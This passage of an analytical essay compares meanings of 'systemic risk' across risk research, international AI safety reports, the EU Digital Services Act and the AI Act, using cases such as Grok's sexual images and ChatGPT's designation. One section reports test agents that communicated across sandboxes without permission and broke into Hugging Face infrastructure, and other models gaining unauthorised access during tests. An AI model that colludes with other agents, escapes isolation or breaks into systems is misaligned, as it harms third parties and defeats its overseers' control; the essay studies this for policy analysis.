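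The OECD counted technology among the forces that change such risks. Networks help people respond to an emergency, but they also give failures more ways to spread. Companies rushing to win a market may introduce a technology before anyone has thought through its effects. The OECD's example was the "millennium bug", the fear that computers would fail in 2000 because of how programmers had written dates decades earlier. As with the trainee loan officers, a decision that seemed harmless could cause trouble years later.

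According to Renn, Lucas and colleagues (2017), in *Things are different today*, the OECD took the concept from specialists in financial markets and widened it. They consider the result too vague, because it does not specify how large the impact must be or how much society must depend on the system. They are just as critical of Kaufman and Scott's financial definition, which they think would apply even to lighting a match, since most of the match's parts break down together. They start instead from examples that most people would accept, such as the 2008 financial crisis and climate change, and identify four properties of systemic risks:

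- They are global.
- They are highly interconnected, with complex causes.
- They are non-linear, so a small change can have a very large effect once a system reaches a tipping point.
- They are stochastic, which means that chance plays a part and more than one future is possible.

Renn and colleagues add that the people facing the possible futures must see at least some of them as catastrophic. Gradual disempowerment would meet this condition, but an ordinary period of job losses and retraining would not.

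The effects of AI on work and autonomy clearly have some of these properties. People in many countries use the same few products, and changes in employment affect education, public finances and politics. The outcome is also uncertain. Non-linearity is much harder to show. Writers' earnings may fall by 5.2%, or doctors' detection of tumours by 6%, but we cannot tell from either figure whether the damage would accelerate past some point. By this standard, the 2026 report documents harms that could become systemic but does not establish that they already are.

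Risk researchers have also studied how a hazard's effects spread through people's reactions. *The social amplification of risk framework* describes secondary and tertiary consequences as "ripples" that people pass on when they talk about a danger and change their behaviour. For example, students who hear that AI is replacing junior loan officers may avoid the profession before many of those jobs have gone. Carey gives a slightly different list of four characteristics: complexity, uncertainty, ambiguity and ripple effects.

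Multiplying a probability by a loss is not enough to assess effects like these. *Advancing Systemic Risk Assessment for Complex, Interdependent Systems* argues that the standard framework assumes a system with clear boundaries, consequences that researchers can trace and uncertainties they can quantify. It proposes seven broader questions, including how failures cascade between systems and over what period. A study of the banks' training decisions would need to follow several employers for many years, but most studies of AI's effects have so far run for only a short time.

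This research resembles the international reports, but that does not prove that one influenced the other. The glossary entries on systemic risk in the 2025 and 2026 reports cite neither the OECD nor Renn.

### A category for leftovers?

One could object that the systemic category merely collects whatever does not fit under malicious use or malfunctions. Carey calls systemic risk a "catch-all term" even outside AI. This is a strong objection to the first two international reports, which treated privacy as a systemic risk, although a model that leaks its training data is malfunctioning and a person who uses AI to uncover someone's secrets is misusing it. They also included copyright infringement, which can happen when a developer copies books to train a model, before anyone has used the model. The definition in the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* did little to explain what these topics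 had in common.

The 2026 definition is better because it includes a mechanism: a change in behaviour, organisations or social structures. The labour market fits it well, since the harm to each person depends on what many employers do. A loan officer who loses a job at one bank can apply to other banks, unless they have all automated the work too. Autonomy is a less obvious fit, because losing a skill or becoming dependent on a chatbot can harm someone even if nobody else uses the product. That harm depends on widespread use only in some cases, such as when a hospital cannot find any doctors who can work without AI.

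Some risks are also hard to classify. Bengio and colleagues put loss of control under malfunctions, but their glossary defines "passive loss of control", in which people undermine their own control by relying too much on AI for important decisions. This closely resembles gradual disempowerment and would fit better under systemic risks.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their three categories are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive. This is reasonable in a scientific review, where the headings organise evidence and misplacing a topic does little damage. A legislator would need a more precise definition, because every successful technology changes how people behave, and the glossary does not specify how large a change must be, or what makes it harmful enough, to count as a risk.

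## Systemic risk in the EU's Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), which predates the AI Act, is the source of the platform-law meaning of "systemic risk", though it does not define the term. It lists four groups of harm to society that the largest online platforms and search engines must assess and reduce. According to CMPF, a research centre on media freedom, "systemic risk" is generally understood to mean risks that affect society pervasively. Companies now build general-purpose models into platforms and search engines, so one product can fall under both the DSA and the AI Act.

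### What platforms must assess

Article 33 covers services with an average of at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The European Commission's list includes YouTube, with 416.6 million users, and LinkedIn, with 45.2 million logged-in users. By the end of August 2026 the Commission had designated 28 services, according to Xinhua's *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under additional regulatory requirements* (2026). In May 2025 the Commission ended the designation of Stripchat, a pornographic site with fewer than 45 million users, and the site's extra duties lapsed four months later.

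Article 34 requires each designated service to assess four groups of harm:

- the spread of illegal content
- negative effects on fundamental rights, such as freedom of expression, media pluralism and non-discrimination
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security
- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being.

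Providers must assess systemic risks every year, and again before they introduce a function that could critically change those risks. They must examine how the design of their services, including the algorithms that recommend posts, contributes to the risks. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks, and independent auditors check their compliance each year.

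Legal content can be harmful enough to create a systemic risk, and illegal content does not automatically create one. Hacker and colleagues point to a recital that emphasises "rapid and wide" spread. Someone who makes a forged nude photograph that ten people see may have committed a crime, but the risk is systemic only if the service could spread such pictures to a great many people.

On 3 December 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had not properly assessed the probability and severity of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Users in the EU had seen these advertisements billions of times. The risk remained largely unchanged over Meta's first four annual reports, according to *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026). If the Commission confirms its finding, it can fine Meta up to 6% of worldwide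 turnover, twice the maximum percentage for providers of general-purpose models under the AI Act.

### How the two EU laws differ

The DSA's extra duties depend on how many users a platform has. A platform with 50 million users must assess its risks even if it shows posts in simple date order, while a platform with 5 million users and a far more manipulative algorithm has no such duty. The AI Act uses capability as its main criterion and reach as a secondary one, so it can cover a frontier model that hardly anyone uses yet.

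Article 3(65) of the AI Act sets conditions that every systemic risk must meet, including a link to high-impact capabilities. Article 34 of the DSA starts from the harm, and the test is whether the service contributes to it. A large platform therefore cannot dismiss discrimination by pointing out that older or simpler platforms discriminate too. Under the DSA, the harm also does not need to affect the Union market, although both laws are based on the same treaty article about the internal market.

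The DSA and the AI Act are also based on different assumptions about how harm spreads. Hacker and colleagues describe the spread as "horizontal" under the DSA, among users, and "vertical" under the AI Act, from a model into the products that companies build on it. Suppose a model generates a false story that a bank is insolvent. If someone posts the story on a large platform and thousands of people share it, the harm spreads horizontally. If software built on the model repeats the story in credit reports for forty banks, the harm spreads vertically, from the model's developer through the software company to the banks, without passing through a platform.

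### Whether a list works better than a definition

Hacker and colleagues think the DSA identifies systemic risk better than the newer AI Act does. The DSA covers a platform for as long as it has enough users, but a model can drop out of the AI Act's systemic-risk category by falling behind the frontier, even if its users and the harm it causes stay the same. The DSA also lists discrimination and elections explicitly, whereas a model provider can dispute whether they meet the conditions in Article 3(65) of the AI Act.

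The main objection is that a list without a definition leaves too much open to political pressure and to negotiation by the platforms. Hacker and colleagues cite several critics who make similar arguments. Griffin expects regulators, companies, civil society and experts to struggle over what such broad, value-laden terms require in practice. Loi, Fabbri and Ferrario point out that a computer scientist and a lawyer can each model the same risk competently and reach incompatible results, with no principled way to choose between them. Palumbo raises a constitutional concern about how much political discretion the law delegates and to whom.

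Environmental damage is a good test of the objection because Article 34 does not mention it. Some scholars argue that it belongs on the list anyway, because climate damage harms public health and fundamental rights. By that reasoning, the list could include almost anything, and a regulator could widen or narrow it to suit current politics.

The DSA is under political pressure. In September 2026, the US Justice Department applied to support X, Elon Musk's social network, in its court challenge to a €120 million fine (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). However, the fine concerned matters such as X's misleading blue checkmarks, not the systemic-risk list. A government that objects to European regulation will probably object to precise rules as well as vague ones.

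The AI Act defines systemic risk, but the words "specific to" in its definition can be read in three ways, so a definition does not prevent negotiation either. The DSA's list at least settles which kinds of harm a platform has to consider, but people can still dispute how serious those harms are and which parts of the service cause them.

### When a model runs inside a platform

Recital 118 of the AI Act covers models embedded in a very large platform or search engine. Because the DSA already requires the company running the service to manage risks, authorities should presume that the company has fulfilled the corresponding duties of the AI Act, unless "significant systemic risks not covered by" the DSA emerge and are identified in the model.

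Suppose a search engine runs on a frontier model. The company's DSA assessment should cover false answers about an election, so the presumption applies to that risk. The assessment would not normally cover the chance that the model escapes its developer's control during internal testing, which has little to do with people searching the web. Once someone identifies that risk, the presumption no longer applies to it, and the provider must address it under Article 55 of the AI Act.

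The word "identified" weakens the arrangement, because a company that can rely on the presumption has less reason to look for risks that would end it. The arrangement also assumes that the DSA assessment examines the model closely. Hacker and colleagues argue that it can work only with a "reciprocal risk analysis", in which the company would ask how the model changes the platform's existing risks, how the platform changes the model's risks, and whether the combination creates new ones. Microsoft, for example, would have to test whether the chatbot in its search engine Bing gives safe answers. It would also have to consider how the chatbot affects which information people find, and what effect a small error rate would have with 119 million monthly users in the EU.

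### The sexual images made with Grok

In late 2025 and early 2026, people on X could ask Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress real people, including children, in photographs. X had built Grok into its platform, so users could make an image and publish it in the same place. Users generated and spread at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse on X, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026).

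The Commission asked X about Grok in September 2025, partly because the chatbot had produced antisemitic posts, according to IT-Online. In January 2026 it ordered X to keep all internal records on Grok until at least the end of the year, according to Brussels Signal's *EC opens formal investigation into Musk’s Grok after sexualised pics go viral* (2026). On 9 January, X limited Grok's image tools on the platform to paying subscribers. But similar tools were reportedly still available elsewhere, including on Grok's own website, according to Creatives Unite's *EU Orders X to Preserve Data Amid Sexualised Deepfakes Furore*.

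On 26 January the Commission opened a formal investigation into X under the DSA. *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) names illegal content, gender-based violence, and serious harm to physical and mental well-being as risks that X may have failed to assess and reduce. The Commission is also examining whether X should have submitted a separate risk assessment before adding Grok's functions. heise's *Sexual deepfakes from Grok on X* reports that the Commission could have imposed interim measures but saw no need for immediate action because X had repeatedly tried to adjust its filters. By 24 July the Commission had listed no findings on Grok, and the case was still open when Vergnolle wrote in early December.

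These images come under at least two of the four groups of systemic risk in Article 34 of the DSA, but Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports assessed Grok as a risk. One of them classified the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". The DSA requires companies to assess a service and its "related systems", and Vergnolle concludes that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system.

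This gives some support to the critics who fear that platforms will shape the rules to suit themselves. But the dispute is about which systems belong in the assessment. X did not exploit the lack of a definition of systemic risk, because child sexual abuse material is clearly illegal content. The Commission could settle the dispute without defining the term, by stating in its decision what counts as a related system, as Vergnolle recommends.

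The Commission could not yet enforce the AI Act's systemic-risk rules in January 2026, and even now they fit the case poorly. Sexual images are not among the four risks specified in the Code of Practice, and Hacker and colleagues note that image models well behind the frontier can also "nudify" people. A provider could therefore argue that the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities. Under the comparative reading, the Commission would have to show that the more advanced model made the risk significantly worse. Much of the added danger on X seems to have come from easy access and a large audience, which the DSA addresses more directly than the AI Act does.

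Lawmakers have since added a ban on AI nudification tools to the AI Act. The ban was not in the Commission's original Digital Omnibus proposal, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* traces it to the Council's negotiating position of March 2026 and a similar demand from the Parliament. The new prohibitions have applied since 2 December 2026, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. Vergnolle asks whether the EU needed another rule or only had to enforce its existing ones. For X, enforcing the DSA might have been enough. A nudification app with a few thousand users is different because it never reaches the threshold of 45 million users, and its model may be far less capable than frontier models.

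### ChatGPT as a search engine

The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The Commission considers that ChatGPT qualifies because searching the web is one of the ways it can answer users' questions. A Commission source quoted in Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform* said the conclusion would have been different if ChatGPT had been part of a social network, as Grok is.

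ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, but many people use ChatGPT without searching the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, report that the Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service". They see a case for treating the chat function as a related system, which would bring it into the risk assessment. If ChatGPT searches the web and gives someone the wrong date for an election, the error clearly belongs in the assessment. But if the assessment covers only search, it might leave out a lonely teenager who becomes dependent on talking to ChatGPT every night, even though the DSA lists both minors and mental well-being.

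The designation also gives outside researchers a right to request data to study systemic risks. Some of the evidence on emotional attachment to chatbots comes from OpenAI itself, and independent researchers could test it if the designation covers the chat function.

OpenAI might now use Recital 118 to argue that its DSA assessment satisfies the AI Act for the models inside ChatGPT. But OpenAI also supplies models to other companies, and a fault that spreads through their products may never affect ChatGPT users. The recital's presumption concerns models embedded in the designated service, so it should not excuse OpenAI from assessing that risk.

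### Who supervises AI inside large platforms

The final Digital Omnibus gives the AI Office exclusive power under the AI Act to supervise AI systems that form all or part of a designated platform or search engine. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence* dates this power to 2 August 2026. The exceptions, which national authorities supervise, include AI used in law enforcement and finance. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* also lists AI in regulated products, certain high-risk uses, border management and justice.

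The AI Office already had power over systems, such as ChatGPT, whose provider also develops the underlying model. The platform rule matters most when different companies make the system and the model. If Reddit built an assistant on another developer's model, the AI Office would supervise Reddit as the assistant's provider. It would not supervise an unrelated company that only used the assistant. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a briefing on the final deal, explains that the power extends to deployers only when they are also the provider or belong to the same undertaking as the provider.

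The AI Office is part of the Commission, which also enforces the DSA's systemic-risk duties. According to Hacker and colleagues, the Commission had left advance investigations of these combined products to its DSA team alone in a recital to its original proposal. Bringing supervision together should help officials share evidence about a chatbot and the platform around it. However, they still have to apply two different tests, and could find that the same sexual images are a systemic risk of the platform but not of the model.

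## How the same harms are classified under each meaning

Platform law and the AI Act can classify the same sexual images differently. The Code of Practice and the International AI Safety Report differ more, because their short lists of systemic risks have no entry in common.

### The Code's list and the international report's list

In the 2026 international report, Bengio and colleagues classify three of the Code's four specified risks as malicious use and the fourth, loss of control, as a malfunction. The two risks they call systemic, labour market disruption and loss of human autonomy, are not on the Code's list. A provider could still identify either one when it searches for further risks, because the Code's examples include economic security and public mental health. It could also decide that neither is systemic.

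The different classifications don't mean that the two groups of experts disagree about what is dangerous. Yoshua Bengio chaired the international report and also helped lead the drafting of the Code. The Code had to use the Act's definition, which depends on capabilities, whereas the report could sort risks by how the harm arises. The Act's "systemic risk" is closer to the scope of the whole report, which covers "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities.

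The lists do overlap in two places, the first of which is manipulation. Bengio and colleagues consider people autonomous only if their values are their own and not the result of manipulation or deception, but they cover manipulation itself in their chapter on malicious use. Suppose a writing assistant nudges millions of users towards the opinions it expresses, without anyone planning it. This effect belongs under autonomy in the report, and it is doubtful that it counts as the "strategic" distortion that the Code requires for manipulation. If a political party pays to have the assistant adjusted before an election, the same nudging is manipulation in both documents.

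The other is loss of control. The international report's chapter on this risk covers active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human oversight. A footnote points to the chapter on autonomy for scenarios similar to passive loss of control, which comes from over-reliance. Over-reliance could also meet the Code's definition, because a bank with no loan officers left may be unable in practice to shut down its model, even though the off switch works. But the causes the Code mentions, such as deception, self-replication and resistance to changed goals, all concern the model's behaviour, so a provider would probably not look for over-reliance when assessing this risk.

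### Eight cases under four meanings

The classifications below follow the comparative reading of the AI Act, under which a risk counts as systemic only if advanced models pose a higher level of it than weaker ones. The financial meaning requires a whole system to break down. The platform-law meaning applies only if the harm comes through a platform or search engine that the Commission has designated as very large.

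| Case | AI Act meaning | Societal meaning | Financial meaning | Platform-law meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with a biological weapon | Yes: specified in the Code | No: malicious use | Disputed: an epidemic could overwhelm hospitals | Yes, on a designated service: public health and security |
| A model escaping control | Yes: specified in the Code | No: malfunction | Disputed: depends on what the model disables | No: unrelated to how people use a platform |
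| Large-scale job loss | Disputed: weaker models can also replace staff | Yes: employers reorganise work | No: firms and banks keep working | No: not a listed harm |
| Ten lenders using one faulty model | No: a weaker model can have the same fault | Disputed: in the 2025 report, dropped in 2026 | Yes: common exposure | No: no designated service involved |
| Discrimination by an older hiring model | No: the model is not among the most advanced | Disputed: a malfunction, but wide use could exclude a group from work | No: hiring continues | Yes, on a designated service: non-discrimination |
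| Mass false information from model errors | Disputed: newer models make fewer errors | Disputed: a malfunction, but people's reliance on AI adds to the harm | Disputed: no measure of breakdown | Yes, on a designated service: elections and public health |
| Energy and climate effects | Disputed: energy use is not a capability | Disputed: in the 2025 report, dropped in 2026 | Disputed: a grid can fail, but emissions act slowly | Disputed: not listed, but harms public health |
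| Break-in at Hugging Face, July 2026 | Disputed: the models were under internal evaluation | No: malfunction | Disputed: the attack spread among agents, but no wider system failed | No: the agents were not part of a designated service |

Under the financial meaning, whether the biological weapon and the escaped model count as systemic risks depends on the effects of what the AI does. An engineered epidemic could fill every hospital in a country at the same time, which would be a breakdown under Kaufman and Scott's definition regardless of its cause. But an investigator using the financial meaning would mostly study the number of beds and how patients move between hospitals, and would not need to know that a model had helped the attacker. An escaped model causes a systemic failure in the financial sense if it shuts down a payment network, but not if it only copies itself to a rented server.

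Whether job loss counts as a systemic risk under the AI Act is disputed, because it depends only partly on how capable a model is. A better model can take over more tasks, which supports treating the risk as specific to advanced models. But a cheap older model may be good enough to answer customers' routine questions, and the losses also depend on what employers decide to do with the model. Mass unemployment would affect the Union market on any interpretation, so it would meet the market condition.

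Under the financial meaning, job loss is a systemic risk only if it happens quickly. If several million people lost their wages within a few months and stopped repaying their mortgages, many banks could fail together. Nothing like this has happened so far.

The ten lenders are the standard example of common exposure, because they all rely on one model and all fail if it does. The "yes" assumes that the ten do most of a country's lending. If they held 2% of the market, other lenders could take over their customers and the system would survive. The lenders' dependence on one model is a change in organisational practice, which the societal meaning requires. But the immediate cause of their losses is a fault in the model, which Bengio and colleagues would call a malfunction.

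The AI Act fits the lenders badly because the danger comes from how many of them use the model. Hacker and colleagues object that defining systemic risk by the advanced capabilities of single models contradicts decades of finance research, which focuses on how the parts of a system interact. They mention old AI systems in banking that keep failing because of technical debt (shortcuts in earlier software that make later faults more likely). Such systems may be far less capable than frontier models. If the ten lenders used a frontier model, the broad reading of the Act could cover the fault, but the comparative reading could cover it only if it were worse than the faults of older models.

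### Discrimination

Hacker and colleagues examine whether discrimination, false information and environmental damage count as systemic risks under the EU's DSA, its AI Act and a framework of their own. Their framework has four criteria: the scale of the harm, whether it damages society beyond the sum of the individual harms, whether it is irreversible, and whether the system is so complex that effects can spread unpredictably. They conclude that all three harms can be systemic by these criteria. The DSA also covers all three to some extent, but they are hardest to classify under the AI Act.

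Discrimination is the easiest of the three harms to classify under the DSA, because Article 34 refers to the right to non-discrimination. If LinkedIn, a designated platform, used a model that ranked women lower for engineering jobs, it would have to assess the risk, however simple the model was. A recruitment agency with a few thousand clients could use the same model without any duty under the DSA. Both uses would fall under the AI Act's separate rules for high-risk systems, because they list recruitment.

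The AI Act's systemic-risk category excludes the older model in either case. For the most advanced models, Hacker and colleagues argue that large-scale discrimination qualifies. They acknowledge that the evidence on bias and model size is mixed. Larger models trained with feedback on their answers can show less explicit bias, such as openly stating that one group is less competent. But one study found that implicit bias, measured by the associations a model makes, increased with size in the Llama and GPT families. They add that bias in advanced models does more damage because these models have more uses and people trust them more. They argue that discrimination also meets the market condition, because biased hiring keeps people out of the jobs that suit them best and biased credit scoring restricts access to capital.

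The market argument is convincing, but the argument about capabilities is weaker. Hacker and colleagues accept that the comparative reading prevails under the current law, and that it requires the most advanced models to pose a significantly higher risk. Mixed evidence does not establish that they do. Their other argument, that advanced models are more widely used, concerns reach, which an old model with 100 million users would also have. Article 3(65) lists reach separately, as one way for a risk to have a significant market impact, so wide use can't also show that the risk is specific to a model's capabilities.

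They also cite the Code, which lists discrimination among the things providers must consider, but that makes it only a candidate for systemic risk. Stronger evidence came after their paper, when the European Commission announced the start of enforcement in August 2026. It named "threats to fundamental rights" alongside the Code's four risks as an example of the large-scale harms that providers must address. The announcement does not bind a court, but a provider that dismissed discrimination altogether would be contradicting its regulator.

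Under the societal meaning, the 2025 international report classified bias as a malfunction, and the 2026 report left it out of its scope. A biased hiring program at a single employer fits the malfunction category well. If most employers in a region use the program, rejected applicants have few other places to apply, and over the years a whole group may drop out of a profession. Hacker and colleagues say that compounding disadvantages of this kind reshape society, which is close to the definition of systemic risk in the 2026 report's glossary. Even then, the financial meaning doesn't apply, because employers keep filling their vacancies and the hiring market does not break down.

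### False information from model errors

A language model *hallucinates* when it presents false or misleading information as fact. Unlike disinformation, hallucination doesn't require intent. Hacker and colleagues find that hallucinations can be systemic risks under the DSA if they concern elections or make false statements about people, but only on designated services, which now include ChatGPT.

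Under the AI Act, a systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities. Hallucinations seem to be the opposite, because they become less common as models improve. In one study of references for research reviews, GPT-3.5 hallucinated 40% of the time and GPT-4 29%. Both models are now several generations old, so the direction of the change matters more than the figures.

Hacker and colleagues see one narrow exception to this. An advanced model may express its errors more convincingly, with sources that look correct, so people are more likely to act on them. Suppose readers acted on 30% of the older model's errors. At an error rate of 40%, 12 answers in 100 would mislead someone into acting. The newer model, with an error rate of 29%, would do more harm per answer only if readers acted on more than about 41% of its errors. This is possible, but it would have to be shown for each kind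 of question, and Hacker and colleagues say it depends on the scenario. The total number of misled readers could also rise if more people use the newer model, but that again is an effect of reach.

Their claim that the Code recognises hallucinations as a potential systemic risk is also open to question. The Future of Life Institute's online edition of the chapter lists the tendency to hallucinate among the propensities, which are sources of risk. The nearest entry among the example risks is "false content". A provider therefore has to consider whether hallucinations could lead to a systemic risk, and may conclude that they do not.

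Under the framework's criteria, a single error is not systemic, however badly it harms one person. Its example is a Norwegian man whom ChatGPT falsely linked to the murder of children. Hallucinations become systemic when they damage a society's shared stock of information, for instance when people stop trusting sources or courts can no longer rely on evidence. The distinction is sensible, but the framework doesn't specify how much trust must be lost. The financial meaning also lacks a threshold here, because public information has no equivalent of a bank's capital to measure.

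Bengio and colleagues classify fabricated information as a reliability problem and therefore a malfunction, but they cover automation bias, the habit of not checking a system's answers, in their chapter on autonomy. When a false answer misleads millions of people, both the error and this habit are usually causes, so the harm falls into two of the report's categories.

### Energy and climate effects

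Environmental damage is the only one of the eight cases without a definite answer under any meaning. Article 34 of the DSA covers it only through its effects on health and fundamental rights, if at all. The 2025 international report listed it as a systemic risk, but the 2026 report leaves it out. The new definition fits it poorly because a data centre's emissions come from its electricity supply rather than from changes in how people live or organise themselves.

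Hacker and colleagues think that environmental damage from AI qualifies as a systemic risk under the AI Act. The damage is disproportionately greater for the most advanced models, because larger models generally need more computing power and "reasoning" models, which work through many intermediate steps before they answer, use more energy per question. Hacker and colleagues cite research by the European Environment Agency and the European Central Bank to show the effect on the market. The Code also lists risks to the environment among its examples.

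One can object that a model's energy use helps produce its capabilities but is not itself one of them. An inefficient developer could use twice as much electricity to train an equally capable model, which would double the climate risk. Hacker and colleagues could answer that, in practice, developers need a great deal of energy to build the most capable models. This answer works on the comparative reading, but only while it remains true. If a more efficient method cut the energy needed by nine tenths, the risk would no longer be specific to the most capable models.

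The condition about the value chain is another obstacle, because emissions don't spread from a model into the products that companies build on it, as a fault in the model does. Each additional product does, however, increase the number of questions the model answers and therefore the energy it uses.

Their own framework classifies environmental harm as systemic mainly because carbon stays in the atmosphere for centuries and the damage affects everyone. The same is true of emissions from steelworks and aircraft. Climate change may well be a systemic risk, as Renn and colleagues also believe, but that doesn't make each industry that contributes to it a systemic risk. A more specific, local danger is that several large data centres could overload a regional grid and cause a blackout. The financial meaning would apply to this with little argument, because the grid's reserve capacity is known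 and its failure is easy to recognise.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in an internal cybersecurity evaluation broke into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. The most detailed outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, which evaluates advanced AI models. METR found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another without permission, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents were supposed to be isolated. Each ran in its own sandbox, a closed testing environment, according to a summary of the same title by one of the investigators (Greenblatt, 2026).

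Advanced capability seems to have mattered, since weaker agents would probably have lost track of what they were doing. According to Arnold and Llerena (2026), *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, the agents ran on two frontier models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased one. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents reliably failed on longer tasks and often could not adapt to unexpected obstacles. Five months later, OpenAI's agents kept up a coordinated attack for several days.

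Interaction between the agents seems to have mattered too. As an invented example, suppose each of 1,200 isolated agents had a one-in-a-thousand chance of attempting an attack. There would be a 70% chance of at least one attempt, but on average only about one agent would be involved. If the agents could communicate, the first one could draw in hundreds of others, so a test of one agent at a time could miss most of the danger. The Code partly allows for this by listing "colluding" with other AI systems as a propensity and interactions between systems as a further source of risk.

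Other incidents suggest that a break-in does not require interaction between agents. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that a Google Gemini model entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test. An Anthropic model also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Neither account mentions hundreds of agents working together. Capability may therefore explain why a break-in was possible at OpenAI, while interaction may explain why so many agents took part. Separating the two properly would require repeating the evaluation with weaker models, and again with agents that really could not communicate.

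The risk clearly falls within the AI Act's category, since cyber offence and loss of control are both on the Code's list. The dispute is about whether the Act applied to these models at the time. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered these insufficient and sent formal requests. It also cites lawyers who think the Act's research exemption puts testing outside the regulator's authority. Andrš disagrees in the case of models that a company never releases.

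*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) concludes that OpenAI had to report this incident under the Act, but that companies may not have to report future ones. This could depend on which models are involved, since an incident with only unreleased models would have a weaker connection to the EU market than one that also involved GPT-5.6 Sol.

Under the societal meaning, the incident is a malfunction, because the agents behaved in ways nobody wanted and the harm did not come from widespread use. It does not meet Bengio and colleagues' definition of loss of control, in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. OpenAI kept control of its models and later let outside investigators study what the agents had done.

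The incident only partly fits the financial meaning. The attack spread from agent to agent, much as trouble spreads between banks, but it compromised only part of one company's infrastructure, and no larger system broke down. Many AI developers store or download models through Hugging Face, so a more destructive attack could have disrupted them all at once. The incident is therefore better evidence that agents can spread harmful behaviour among themselves than that they can bring down a system.

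### Which cases separate the meanings

Four of the cases best distinguish the meanings, because each is definitely systemic under only one meaning, and that meaning differs for each case. A model escaping control is systemic under the AI Act, large-scale job loss under the societal meaning, ten lenders using the same faulty model under the financial meaning, and an older hiring model on a large platform under the DSA. When an author's use of "systemic risk" is unclear, asking which of these four cases they would call systemic will usually settle it.

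Help with a biological weapon is the only case that definitely counts as a systemic risk under two meanings, and one of those requires a designated service to have given the help. Mass false information definitely counts only under the DSA, but no meaning rules it out, and with some added facts it could count under all four. Suppose a frontier model inside a very large search engine gives millions of people wrong medical advice during an epidemic. Its errors are more convincing than those of older models, so the case falls under the comparative reading of the AI Act. People no longer check such answers with a doctor, which is a change in behaviour that the societal meaning covers. So many people fall seriously ill in the same week that hospitals across the country have to turn patients away, which is a breakdown in the financial sense. Because the advice came through a designated service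 and harmed public health, it is also a systemic risk under the DSA.

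## Whether duties on model providers can control these risks

The AI Act places its systemic-risk duties on the companies that develop the most capable models. Such a company can test whether its model would help someone build a weapon or would evade human control. It can learn much less from testing one model about how many lenders will depend on it, how it will behave among other companies' agents, or how many jobs employers will cut because of it. Critics therefore doubt that a law focused on individual models can control risks that arise from use, interaction or dependence.

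### Carey's argument

Carey argues that lawmakers, who did not know what harm general-purpose models would do, made this uncertainty a legal category instead of resolving it. The Act's standard of high-impact capabilities compares new models with existing ones but does not specify what might go wrong. Carey thinks the compute threshold is equally empty, and applies to it the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's remark about legal formulas that "merely give the impression that something is happening".

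The Act leaves much of the decision about what counts as a systemic risk to the providers. They assess their own models and took part in drafting the Code of Practice. Carey expects them to concentrate on risks that engineers can quantify, and cites the demotion of fundamental rights in the third draft of the Code as an example.

Finally, the Act separates models from systems. A model can cause harm only once someone builds it into a system, yet a company that builds a product on a frontier model has only transparency duties unless the product is high-risk. Carey calls this a blind spot and warns that companies could put powerful models into products that the law treats as minimal-risk.

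Carey still wants general-purpose AI to be regulated. The complaint is that the concept of systemic risk creates more uncertainty than it removes.

### Uncertainty as a legal category

One of Carey's examples is an EU rule on the mesh size of fishing nets, meant to spare small fish. Scientists later questioned the rule because catching the large fish left a stock less likely to produce large ones. The law had turned a provisional finding into a fixed norm. Carey fears the same for AI, where the science is younger and any revision of the threshold will rely on models that already exist.

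But a rule based on provisional science can still be better than none, and the AI Act produces some of the missing knowledge by requiring evaluations and incident reports. Carey also treats whether a company falls under the rules and what it then has to guard against as one question. The threshold settles the first question fairly well, since a company usually knows in advance whether its model will exceed the threshold. Carey's criticism is much stronger on the second, because the words "specific to" in the definition still have three possible readings.

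Ebers (2024) makes a related objection in *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, a paper supported by the technology industry association CCIA Europe. Risk-based regulation works best when people can estimate how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, and Ebers argues that nobody can do this for effects on "society as a whole". The Code deals with this by letting companies express their estimates in words, such as "moderate" or "critical". This avoids false precision, but two companies may mean different things by "moderate".

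### What providers decide for themselves

Carey worked from the third draft of the Code. The final text requires every signatory to assess four named risks and to consider harms to fundamental rights, so providers have less freedom to choose which risks to assess than Carey feared. They have more freedom in deciding how much risk is acceptable, because under the Code's safety and security chapter, as published by the Future of Life Institute, each signatory sets and justifies its own criteria and applies them to its own model.

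Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) describes how much a developer's scoring decisions can matter. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra for dangerous capabilities, it counted refusals as successes, assuming the model could have done the task. If a model completes 30 of 100 dangerous tasks, fails at 30 and refuses 40, it scores 70% under OpenAI's rule, but 30% if refusals count as failures. OpenAI's choice is the more cautious one, and the company disclosed it, but nothing required OpenAI to present it as a choice.

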